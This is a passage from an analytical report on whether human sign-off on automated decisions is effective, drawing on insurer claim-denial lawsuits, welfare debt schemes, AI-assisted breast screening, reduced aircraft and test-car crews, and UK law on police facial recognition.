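Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that Judge Dale Drozd rejected this reading of the plans in March 2025, writing that it would allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He let claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition go ahead, but dismissed the claim that Cigna had wrongly withheld benefits because the patients hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also dismissed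 from the case three patients whose insurance claims, according to Cigna, had never gone through PxDx. At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a legal wrong, so the ruling doesn't establish how long Cigna's doctors spent reviewing claims.

The case has since moved slowly. *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which the two sides filed in August, records that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages and that the court had set a trial for 30 November 2027. The case shares witnesses with a similar one in Connecticut. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that on 30 October the patients asked to represent a class of 3 million people. They argued that a class action was the only realistic way to handle the claims, since few people would hire a lawyer over a $350 bill.

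UnitedHealth and Humana are being sued over a different tool, nH Predict, which estimates how many days of rehabilitation a patient should need. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the tool's estimate, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If that is right, those employees had little room to disagree with the tool, however much time they spent on a patient.

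The newsletter also explains the widely repeated claim that the tool is wrong 90% of the time. The lawsuit alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of a million denials, that would mean 2,000 appeals and 1,800 reversals. Nobody examined the other 998,000, so the true error rate could be anywhere from near zero to near 100%.

In 2023, insurers in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the public health scheme for older Americans, denied 3.2 million requests. Patients appealed about 12% of those denials and won more than 80% of the appeals, so insurers reversed roughly one denial in ten. The share of denials that were wrong is probably higher, since some patients with good cases must have given up, but it is very unlikely to be as high as 80%, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

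### A missing check and a check in name

Robodebt's designers took officers out of most cases, and anyone who asked which officer had investigated a debt could have learned that nobody had. However, the proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March 2015 said there would be no change to how officials assessed income. At Cigna, each denial letter ended with a doctor's name, so most patients would have had no reason to doubt that someone had considered their case. Van Terheyden grew suspicious because he was a doctor and found the wording vague.

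A check that exists only in name is therefore harder to discover. Internal spreadsheets were needed to show how fast Cigna's doctors worked, and the company had them only because it gave the doctors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared. A police force could create the same kind of evidence by logging the time between an officer opening an alert and accepting it. Short times could expose a check that nobody was really performing, though a long time wouldn't prove that the officer had compared the faces.

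Keeping a human reviewer has some value even if they do very little. The doctor could have stopped and opened a file, and it is quicker for an employer to give an existing reviewer more time than to rebuild a department. But a reviewer's signature also makes other safeguards seem unnecessary. Once Michigan's agency admitted that its computer was deciding alone, the obvious remedy was to bring in staff, but that could not fix the thousands of wrong findings in which staff had already taken part.

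Judge Drozd's objection to pushing a button would make sense in a police case too. An officer who accepts every alert without reading it has arguably not formed the suspicion that an arrest usually requires. Drozd's ruling interprets American health plans and has no force in English law, but it shows how a court might treat a decision that someone signed without exercising judgement.

These cases don't show how often reducing human checks goes wrong, because inquiries and lawsuits focus on schemes that failed badly. According to ProPublica, the public Medicare and Medicaid programmes automatically block payment of wrongly coded claims but don't automatically reject any on medical grounds. A system like that could work well for decades without prompting an inquiry. Other schemes may be failing now because nobody has questioned the human sign-off. To estimate a failure rate, researchers would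 need to test reduced checking before anyone adopts it, as they have in cancer screening.

### What carries over to policing

A proper check costs about as much for a small case as for a large one. Cigna wouldn't spend a few hundred dollars reviewing a claim worth about the same, and a police force may not want to spend a detective's day corroborating a match in a £50 theft. A force short of money will probably drop corroboration first in minor cases, where that is easiest to defend, even though an innocent person arrested for shoplifting still spends the night in a cell.

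Checking more cases can also mean checking weaker ones. Australian officers had already reviewed the files most likely to contain an overpayment, and Robodebt extended the checks to the rest. If police search every leftover image before closing a case, many of the new searches will probably involve poorer pictures or offenders who aren't in the database. If a force expects those searches to succeed as often as its earlier ones, it will trust too many of the matches.

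Both welfare systems also moved work from officials to the people they accused. Australia's department saved the cost of contacting employers by making recipients find their old payslips. Police do something similar when they act on a match without corroboration and leave the person to prove where they were. Even Trevis Williams, who was far too tall to be the man police wanted, spent two days in custody. People who keep good records or can afford a lawyer will cope better, much as van Terheyden's medical training helped him with his appeal.

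Police have an advantage over Cigna's doctors, because an officer meets the person before making an arrest. In Michigan, more than a thousand fraud findings were reversed after the agency reached the claimant, which suggests that contact uncovers mistakes. A wrongly matched person can also answer at once, without finding a form or waiting seven months. But this helps only if the officer is willing to believe the answer, and Shaun Thompson's identity documents did not persuade the officers who stopped him.

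Current live systems are also far more accurate than Michigan's MiDAS was. About one in 180 of the Met's alerts is wrong, so an officer who accepted them all would cause much less harm per decision than an employee who accepted every MiDAS finding. Image searches are a closer comparison to MiDAS because they can return a much larger share of wrong matches.

Police errors may be harder to find, however. Robodebt and MiDAS applied one faulty method to everybody, so a lawyer who understood one case could see what was wrong with thousands of others. A false face match usually depends on a chance resemblance between two people, and the next person the software misidentifies may never hear of the first. Even a biased algorithm's errors look unrelated until somebody collects them.

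Courts provide another safeguard, but an incomplete one. If the police charge someone, prosecutors have to prove the case, whereas a benefit recipient or a patient usually has to start the appeal. Australia had a tribunal for welfare appeals throughout Robodebt, and the inquiry found that the tribunal did nothing to stop the scheme. A trial also comes late. Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail before her case was dismissed. If the police release someone without charge, no court will examine the match unless that person sues, and many will decide, like most of Cigna's patients, that suing isn't worth the trouble.

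## Human checks in cancer screening, cockpits and test vehicles

Robodebt's designers removed the human check and learned about the errors later. Researchers in Sweden instead ran a randomised trial to test whether breast screening would miss more cancers if doctors did fewer readings. Europe's aviation regulator has so far declined to let airlines leave one pilot alone at the controls of a passenger jet while the other sleeps. Uber cut the crew of its self-driving test cars from two people to one, and about five months later one of those cars killed a pedestrian.

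### Two readers for every scan

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. In many screening programmes, two radiologists (doctors who interpret medical images) read each one independently and may discuss doubtful cases with colleagues. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the work as repetitive, with radiologists reading hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer.

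Cancers in screening are about as rare as false alerts at the Met, where about 5.6 of every 1,000 alerts are wrong. In the half of the Swedish trial where two specialists read each scan without AI, doctors diagnosed cancer in about 6.8 of every 1,000 women, either at screening or over roughly the next two years. Screening found only 74% of those cancers, although some of the others may not have been visible yet.

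*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* warns that several countries struggle to sustain double reading because they have too few experienced breast radiologists. This shortage gives screening programmes much the same reason as police forces to want software to do some of the checking.

### Sweden's randomised trial

The MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial randomly divided 105,934 women into two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In one group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other, a commercial AI product scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, scans that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those that scored 10 went to two. The software also helped the radiologists spot suspicious findings.

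Radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. Dropping the second reader for everyone would have cut it by about 50%, so the great majority of women in the AI group had only one reader. Every scan still had at least one human reader.

The researchers looked for harm in stages. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a safety analysis of the first 80,033 women. Screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, and 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm. The difference in cancers fell just short of statistical significance, but there was no sign that AI reduced detection. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, gives later figures of 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000, or 29% more cancers found with AI.

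A count of cancers found doesn't show how many the readers missed. To learn that, the researchers had to wait for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, or about 82 women compared with 93.

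The researchers had decided beforehand that the AI arrangement would pass if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. The plausible range ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so it passed narrowly. The trial supports only the claim that the AI group did not do much worse. News headlines said that AI had cut interval cancers by 12%, but that was a difference of 11 women, which could easily be chance.

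Screening with AI also found a larger share of all diagnosed cancers (80.5%, compared with 73.8%). This is less impressive than it sounds because it found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives later, or it may lead to treatment for cancers that would never have done harm. The European panel leans towards the first possibility because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

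MASAI is still strong evidence that an organisation can nearly halve human checking without missing many more errors. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that the researchers think the results could justify using AI in screening, particularly where staff are short.

A police force couldn't simply copy the method. In breast screening, the software and the radiologist both look for cancer, so it makes sense to add a second reader when the software finds signs of it. An officer reviewing a face match is looking for the software's mistakes, and the hardest to spot are strangers with high scores. Scores are still of some use, since every alert above today's threshold was correct at Soho and Romford in the Met's early trials. But a force that sent only low-scoring matches to a second reviewer would leave the closest lookalikes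 to one person. It might do better to send matches that involve a poor image, a failed earlier search or a suspect who lives 100 miles from the crime.

### When the software misleads the radiologist

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested what radiologists do when the software is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

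When the suggestion was correct, inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 80% of the time and very experienced ones 82%. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were right 20% of the time and the very experienced ones, who did best, only 46%.

Diagnostic Imaging points out that the researchers didn't test the radiologists without AI. The 12 scans may therefore have been harder than the others, and the wrong suggestions may not explain the whole drop. A wrong rating can also be too high, so not every wrong rating is a missed cancer.

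AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a later experiment in which the median share of cancers that readers caught fell from 71% to 39% when the software wrongly indicated that a scan was clear. The readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time.

In the face-matching experiment by Howard and colleagues, labels made people more willing to say "same", but there was no sign that they looked less carefully. The tasks may explain the difference. A radiologist has to search a large image for something small, while an officer judging an alert already has the two faces side by side. An officer who relies on software to pick clips from hours of CCTV has a task more like the radiologist's, and may be more likely to stop looking where the software found nothing.

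MASAI's single readers presumably faced the same danger whenever the software gave a low score to a scan with a cancer in it. The AI group probably did well overall because the software helped its readers more often than it misled them. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, and no hospital would knowingly buy software that was wrong that often. The experiments and the trial are compatible because the trial measured overall results, while the experiments measured how readers did when the software was wrong. A police force could likewise have excellent overall accuracy and still give very little protection to the few people its software misidentifies.

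One way to avoid the problem is to hide the software's result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, which kept both radiologists and added AI as an independent third reader. The radiologists didn't see the AI's results, and a high AI score could send a scan to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The three readers together did better than conventional reading. But this method still needs both radiologists, so it does little to help a programme that is short of them.

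Routine use of AI may also weaken the skill that human checks depend on. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for bowel growths that could become cancerous, and software can highlight them on the screen. Researchers in Poland reported in 2025 that after clinics introduced such software, doctors found growths in a smaller share of the patients they examined without it than before. The study wasn't randomised, so differences in patients or workload might explain some of the fall. If the effect is real, a trial that recruits for 20 months could miss it, because most of its readers learned the job without AI and have had little time to lose the skill.

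### One pilot at the controls

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency requires two pilots at the controls of every jet airliner. Long flights can need three or four pilots so that they can take turns resting. Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost* reports that the manufacturers Airbus and Dassault asked the agency in 2017 to consider whether commercial flights could operate with one pilot.

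The more limited version of the idea, extended minimum-crew operations, would leave one pilot at the controls during cruise while the other sleeps. AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase* explains that some long flights could then carry two pilots instead of three or four. Supporters say little happens during cruise and that cockpit crews have shrunk before. In the 1950s, a crew could include a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator as well as two pilots. Existing rules also let one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes while the other flies.

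EASA would accept the new arrangement only if it was at least as safe as two pilots. The agency commissioned a study from Dutch and German aerospace research centres. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes the results, which draw on a survey of pilots, interviews with industry, earlier research, and experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators.

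Much of a second pilot's work was hard to replace. In an older simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague had become subtly incapacitated, and the researchers found no instrument that could detect this as well as a human. In one of the new simulations, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and nobody corrected the mistake until the other pilot came back. After waking, a pilot may think poorly for up to 35 minutes. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeping pilot may have only 15 seconds to wake up, understand what is happening and put on a mask.

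Pilots left alone also struggled to stay alert. In the simulator, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The solo periods in the experiments lasted 150 minutes, while healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet visits on average.

Some of the results favoured the manufacturers. Crews handled an engine fire about as well after an interrupted solo period as they did otherwise, and the experiment detected no effect of having just woken up. But few crews took part, and when the fire started, the second pilot was already awake and in the cockpit.

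The manufacturers had told the researchers that new aircraft would monitor the pilot's condition, but gave no details of how the monitoring would work or what it could detect. Rutten and colleagues therefore didn't assume that it would work, and concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate equal safety. The missing information weakened the case for the change in aviation, whereas the police expansion went ahead even though the Met had declined to tell Garbett how many officers were on its deployments.

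Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on how long pilots can work, and they found no sign of plans to do so. If the limits stayed, airlines would pay for new equipment and training without the savings on crews that had made the idea attractive.

The report gives the contractors' opinion and doesn't bind EASA. But AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that the agency itself concluded it needs more research and new technology before it can recommend the change. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that EASA had already postponed its decision from 2027 to 2030.

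Pilots' organisations opposed the plan throughout. Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* includes a statement, credited to the international pilots' federation IFALPA, that calls the study "a firm reminder that safety cannot be compromised for commercial convenience". IFALPA also told the assembly of the UN's aviation agency that automation can make two pilots safer but can't make up for the loss of one. It doubted that the new risks could ever be reduced to a tolerable level. That goes further than the study, which found only that the case for one pilot was unproven. Pilots also have jobs to protect, so it mattered that independent research showed their objections had substance.

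An October 2026 survey of 7,200 pilots by the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, could support either side. AVweb's *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (2026) reports that 76.8% of them had at least one microsleep while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks. Tired pilots may have been more likely to respond, but even a much lower figure would be a good reason to have someone else in the cockpit. Manufacturers could reply that pilots with a bed and a planned rest period would be less tired.

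### Uber's second operator

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber's engineers had programmed the car to hold back hard braking for a second then, partly to avoid reacting to false alarms, and relied on the human operator to take over.

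The operator's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before impact. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road, ready to take control, and the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, with a tablet that made the notes easier to record. It told investigators that this allowed it to run more test cars. A police force would spread its staff in a similar way if it gave each camera operator more sites to watch.

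The tablet made note-taking simpler, but in the NTSB's view the second person had also provided another chance to spot a hazard and reminded the driver of her responsibilities. A driver working alone also had to look away from the road to use the tablet. It is hard to know whether a second operator would have prevented this crash, since that person might have been looking at the laptop. But a colleague in the next seat would have made it much harder for the driver to watch television.

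Uber had also removed other safeguards. Its system switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the built-in braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the crash and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber had a technical or practical reason for each decision, but together they made safety depend on one person paying attention.

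Uber could have found out that its operators' attention was unreliable. A camera in each car recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Even these limited checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year. The operator in the crash had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode and received an award for her work in late 2017. On the night of the crash, she looked down for nearly a third of the trip, including 26.5 seconds straight on an earlier pass through the stretch of road where the woman died.

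The NTSB described this as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully when it seldom fails. Its investigators cite research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in more reliable systems. Deliberately watching a television show is an extreme case. The agency named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and the pedestrian's decision to cross away from a crosswalk as a contributing factor, but it also blamed Uber for weak supervision and for failing to guard against complacency. ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack* quotes the agency's chairman, who called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions.

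Uber didn't need outside approval to move to one operator, because Arizona let developers test cars with a person inside without applying for permission. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* reports that the state had collected no safety data from developers, although Uber's cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves. Most were minor, but in one the operator had to take control to avoid a head-on collision.

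When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. It also installed cameras that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.

### Which of these safeguards policing has

A missed breast cancer usually grows until a woman or her doctor notices it, and researchers can then link it to the earlier scan. A fatal crash is impossible to overlook, but a wrong face match often leaves no trace, especially if it came from an image search. To find those errors, police forces would have to follow up cases that ended without a charge, much as the Swedish researchers followed up women whose scans had seemed clear.

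British policing's rules on permission are closer to Arizona's than to those of European aviation. The Met sets its own policy on how many officers run a deployment, and could give one operator ten sites without first proving that the check would work as well. The data protection regulator and the police inspectorate examine forces' practices, which is more than Arizona did with Uber. But they mostly do so after a force has chosen its staffing, put cameras on lamp posts and come to depend on the arrests.

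Pilots have a personal reason to defend keeping a second pilot in the cockpit, because they would die in the same crash as their passengers. An officer who approves a wrong match doesn't risk being arrested as a result. Checking faces is also one task among many for most officers, so they have less reason to campaign for the time to do it properly. The strongest criticism of police practice has come from outsiders such as Big Brother Watch and Garbett, and from the former detective Mike Neville. Unlike serving pilots, they don't do the job every day, and they often have to request basic figures through information requests.

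The MASAI trial compared different amounts of human review. None of the Met's trials appears to have done this, but a police force could do it by randomly sending half of its alerts to one reviewer and the other half to two.

The force would, however, have to plant wrong matches among the real ones, because far too few errors occur naturally to compare the two halves of a trial. MASAI needed almost 106,000 women to produce about 175 interval cancers. The Met has about 20 known false alerts a year, so each half of a year-long trial would contain about ten. If two reviewers missed 20% of the planted errors and one reviewer missed 30%, a trial would need about 300 planted errors in each half to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference.

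## Laws and working methods meant to keep review effective

Several laws already require a person to take part before police act on a match, but they are much less strict about whether that person could have caught a mistake.

### What British law asks of the reviewer

The main British rules are in the law enforcement part of the *Data Protection Act 2018*. Parliament rewrote them in 2025, and the new version has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. The Act counts a decision as fully automated unless a person had "meaningful" involvement in it. A force therefore can't avoid the rules by having an officer click "accept" on everything.

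The rules apply to significant decisions, meaning those with an adverse legal effect on the person or a similarly serious effect. An arrest clearly qualifies, but a two-minute conversation on the pavement may not. A stored record of where someone walked probably doesn't qualify unless police use it against them.

The Act restricts face matching more than most data processing because it classes biometric data that identifies a person as sensitive. If a significant decision relies even partly on sensitive data, it needs meaningful human involvement unless the person explicitly consented or the law requires or authorises an automated decision. People walking past a camera haven't given explicit consent, so police who wanted to automate an arrest decision would need legal authority. These sections don't define how specific that authority must be.

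Parliament loosened the rules for other personal data. The ICO, the data protection regulator, says in *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* that law enforcement agencies can now make significant automated decisions in more circumstances. They must normally tell the person about the decision and let them respond, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Police can skip these steps when necessary for one of several listed reasons, as long as someone reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

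The reasons for using the exemption in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* include preventing and detecting crime, which is most of what police do. The government's guide to the Act calls the reasons "certain, limited" and mentions national security and the obstruction of an inquiry. The exemption doesn't lift the separate restriction on sensitive data such as faces. If it did, a later review would be little use to someone who had already been held overnight.

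The weak point is the word "meaningful", which the Act doesn't define. When the changes became law, the technology minister promised meaningful human involvement in automated decisions, and Big Issue's *From the NHS to the DWP* reported campaigners' fears that it would be a rubber stamp. Ministers can make regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve, listing cases that do or don't count as meaningful involvement. These could rule out approval by a reviewer who had two seconds to look, or accept any trained officer's approval, however quick.

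### Rules in Europe and the United States

Since February 2025, the European Union's 2024 AI Act has barred any decision with an adverse legal effect on a person if the decision rests solely on the output of a live biometric identification system. An officer might satisfy this rule just by glancing at the screen and agreeing, because the Act doesn't define "solely" by how much work the officer does. The Act doesn't apply to British police.

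A stronger rule in the same Act requires at least two people to verify an identification separately before anyone acts on it. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority. EU or national law can exempt policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the rule disproportionate. Police aren't exempt without such a law, but governments can use one to remove the second check where a mistake could lead to an arrest. The two-person rule is one of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which take effect later than its bans.

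New York police policy treats a facial recognition match as an investigative lead that does not by itself give officers probable cause, the American legal standard for an arrest. Detectives can get around such a rule if a witness picks the same face, a loophole that Detroit's settlement tried to close.

Washington State bars police from using a facial recognition match as the only basis for probable cause. It also requires "meaningful human review" when government agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions. Reviewers must have training and the authority to change the decision, but a reviewer who meets both requirements could still accept every wrong match.

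### What the courts decided

British courts have ruled on two major challenges to live facial recognition. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, brought the first against South Wales Police. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. It also found that the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex.

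In the South Wales facial recognition case, the lower court was reassured that an officer checked every alert. The Court of Appeal held that this did not resolve the concern about bias, because the equality duty required the force to look into possible bias before it acted, and because people also misidentify faces. The judges did not measure how well officers checked alerts, but they did not accept the checks as a substitute for testing the software.

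Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, brought the second challenge. It concerned only the Met's policy of September 2024, according to *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the High Court's summary of the April ruling. They argued that the policy left too much discretion over where, why and against whom officers could use the cameras, and was therefore too vague to justify interfering with privacy, expression and assembly.

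The court disagreed. The policy allows deployments for crime or missing-person hotspots, for protective security operations, and where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be at a particular place. It also sets criteria for watchlists and requires senior officers to authorise deployments. The judges called this "a far cry from the 'hunch'" of an individual officer.

Neither side asked the court to decide how well officers judge alerts. Thompson and Carlo didn't argue that the policy was disproportionate or that the Met had breached its equality duty. The judges refused to admit expert reports on the technology's reach and effectiveness, because effectiveness was irrelevant to whether the policy was clear enough. The law firm DWF's *High Court backs live facial recognition with clear legal limits* also describes the case as depending on whether the framework was clear and constrained.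 In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, Page (2026) argues that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered.

The ruling therefore supports the Met's claim that its policy is lawful, but it isn't evidence that officers catch mistakes. A lawsuit over a single detention would come closer to testing that, because the court would have to ask what the officers knew and why they kept holding someone after seeing his documents, though it would examine only that one stop.

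### The government's plan of November 2026

On 4 November the government promised a specific law on police facial recognition, a statutory code of practice and an independent watchdog. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), police will be allowed to use the technology only when they believe wanted people could be present in an area. With more than 18,000 faces on a London watchlist, almost any busy street could meet that test. A stricter test, requiring that wanted people are likely to be present, would help reviewers because more of the alerts they saw would be correct.

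The watchdog will advise on standards and scrutinise police practice. In extreme cases it could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. The announcement also requires independent testing for bias, but testing the software alone would not detect a reviewer who accepts whatever it suggests. In the announcement, Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, welcomed the plan "with a real police officer making the final decision a human one". The announcement sets no minimum time for that officer to decide and no maximum number of alerts one person may judge.

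The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), its response to the public consultation, promises "specific powers and obligations" for those who use the technology. Existing law permits automated decisions on sensitive data when another law authorises them, so the new powers could unintentionally allow police to act on a match without meaningful human involvement. Parliament could avoid any doubt by stating in the bill that the powers don't allow this.

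The response also calls for systems to be properly evaluated and continually reviewed, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). If "system" includes the officer at the screen, this requirement could become the basis for testing reviewers. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, had asked for a framework whose scope depends on what tools do, covering any that identify, match, monitor or profile people. Such a framework would cover software that selects which CCTV clips an officer watches.

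William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan, but in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) he asked what meaningful oversight would look like in practice, how national operating standards would emerge, and which rules would be in the law itself rather than the code. He also asked whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise. A watchdog without the staff to observe deployments would have to rely on forces' paperwork, much as earlier auditors did.

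Big Brother Watch called the promise of codes "totally inadequate" because they offer "little legal accountability if breached", and wants police to stop expanding the technology until safeguards are in place. A code can have some force, since a judge may exclude identification evidence from a trial if police breached the existing code on it. But that helps only people who are charged, so the objection is strongest for the most common kind of mistake, in which officers stop someone and then release them.

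### Can a human check make things worse?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring human oversight often do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required oversight to be meaningful. He argues that none of those seven gave a standard for judging whether a particular form of oversight was meaningful.

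He begins with evidence that people are bad at correcting algorithms, accepting wrong advice and rejecting good advice. He cites the Met's early trials, in which officers judged about three times as many matches credible as were correct. American judges, by contrast, often overrule software that estimates a defendant's risk, but they tend to do so by jailing people it recommended releasing, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on others with the same score.

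Green then argues that unreliable human review helps keep faulty tools in use. The Supreme Courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in sentencing partly because judges kept their discretion. Officials can cite the human reviewer instead of asking whether the tool is good enough, and when something goes wrong, they can blame the employee who approved the tool's output. The British government came close to doing this when it responded to evidence of bias in the national face-search algorithm by citing police training and working practices.

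He would require an agency to justify in writing why the tool suits the decision, and to show evidence that the proposed human check works and that people decide better with the algorithm than without it. The public would see this justification, and a democratic body would have to approve it before the agency used the tool. He doesn't want to remove the human or ban every algorithm.

One reply to Green is that much of his evidence concerns predictions. An officer can find out on the spot whether the man in front of her is called Shaun Thompson, while a judge has no way to check whether a defendant will commit a crime next year. Green's pessimism therefore applies more to officers checking a match on a screen than to officers talking to the person in the street, which is how officers in the Met's trials discovered 14 wrong matches. Green himself mentions an American child welfare agency where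 staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

Supporters of live cameras could also reply that false alerts are now so rare that the case for using the cameras doesn't depend on the reviewer. That argument doesn't apply to image searches, which can return many more wrong people.

Official approval can also become a formality. A police board might approve a long report that few of its members have read, and the force could halve the number of reviewers a year later. Green's proposal would work better if approval expired, or if it depended on staffing and test results that the force had to keep reporting.

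These replies limit his argument but don't answer its central point. A police force should test the human check before counting it as a reason to adopt a system. In the Bridges case, the Court of Appeal took a similar view of bias.

### Judging the faces before seeing the score

The easiest change is to hide the score, the rank and the alleged offence until the reviewer has rated how alike the two faces are. South Wales trainers told operators to ignore the scores, but some read high ones aloud anyway, so hiding them would probably work better than another instruction. In image searches, the software could also shuffle the candidates. The user would write down the features of the unknown face before seeing any candidates, which would make it harder to notice only the features that match.

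Officers who can't see the score still know that the software found a match, because they received an alert. To hide the result too, the system would have to include pairs it had not matched among those it shows officers. Judging by the experiment by Howard and colleagues, hiding the result might prevent about a quarter of the wrong matches that reviewers accept, though nobody appears to have tested this with police.

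Hiding scores takes almost no staff time once the supplier has changed the display. If the Met had mixed in one extra pair for each of its roughly 2,370 alerts between January and August 2026, officers across the force would have spent a total of about 40 hours judging the extra pairs, at a minute each. The system would have to hold back the extra pairs whenever a real alert was waiting.

### A second reviewer

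The benefit of a second, independent reviewer depends on how a force combines the two reviewers' answers. The table continues the example of 1,000 alerts, 40 of them wrong. It assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated and that they tell faces apart as well as the volunteers did on the hardest pairs in the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues.

| Arrangement | Correct alerts accepted, of 960 | Wrong alerts let through, of 40 |
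|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 864 | 21 |
| One stricter reviewer | 778 | 14 |
| Two reviewers who must both accept | 778 | 11 |
| Two reviewers whose ratings the force averages | 778 | 8 |

Most of the improvement from requiring two approvals comes from a stricter standard, which one reviewer could apply alone. Averaging the two reviewers' ratings works better because it takes into account how sure each person was. If one thinks the faces are probably the same and the other is certain they aren't, averaging leads to a rejection. In the formula, averaging two unrelated ratings multiplies sensitivity by the square root of two, from 1.24 to 1.75. Real gains would be smaller, because close lookalikes tend to fool most people.

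An extra reviewer for four hours at each of the Met's 240 deployments over eight months would have taken 960 hours, less than one full-time job. A shared remote reviewer would need even less time. For image searches, only accepted matches need a second check. If one in ten of the country's 300,000 yearly searches produced such a match and each check took ten minutes, the work would occupy two or three full-time officers nationally.

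The Met's policy tells users who doubt a match to consider asking a colleague before rejecting it. The Met could start by instead requiring a colleague's opinion before a user accepts a doubtful match, which would take a similar amount of work and protect innocent people better.

### Planted errors

Airport security staff look at thousands of harmless bags for each one with a weapon in it. To keep them alert, many airports use software that occasionally inserts a picture of a gun or knife into the X-ray of a real bag. A screener who spots it presses a button and then learns it was a test. Managers can count how many of these images each screener misses.

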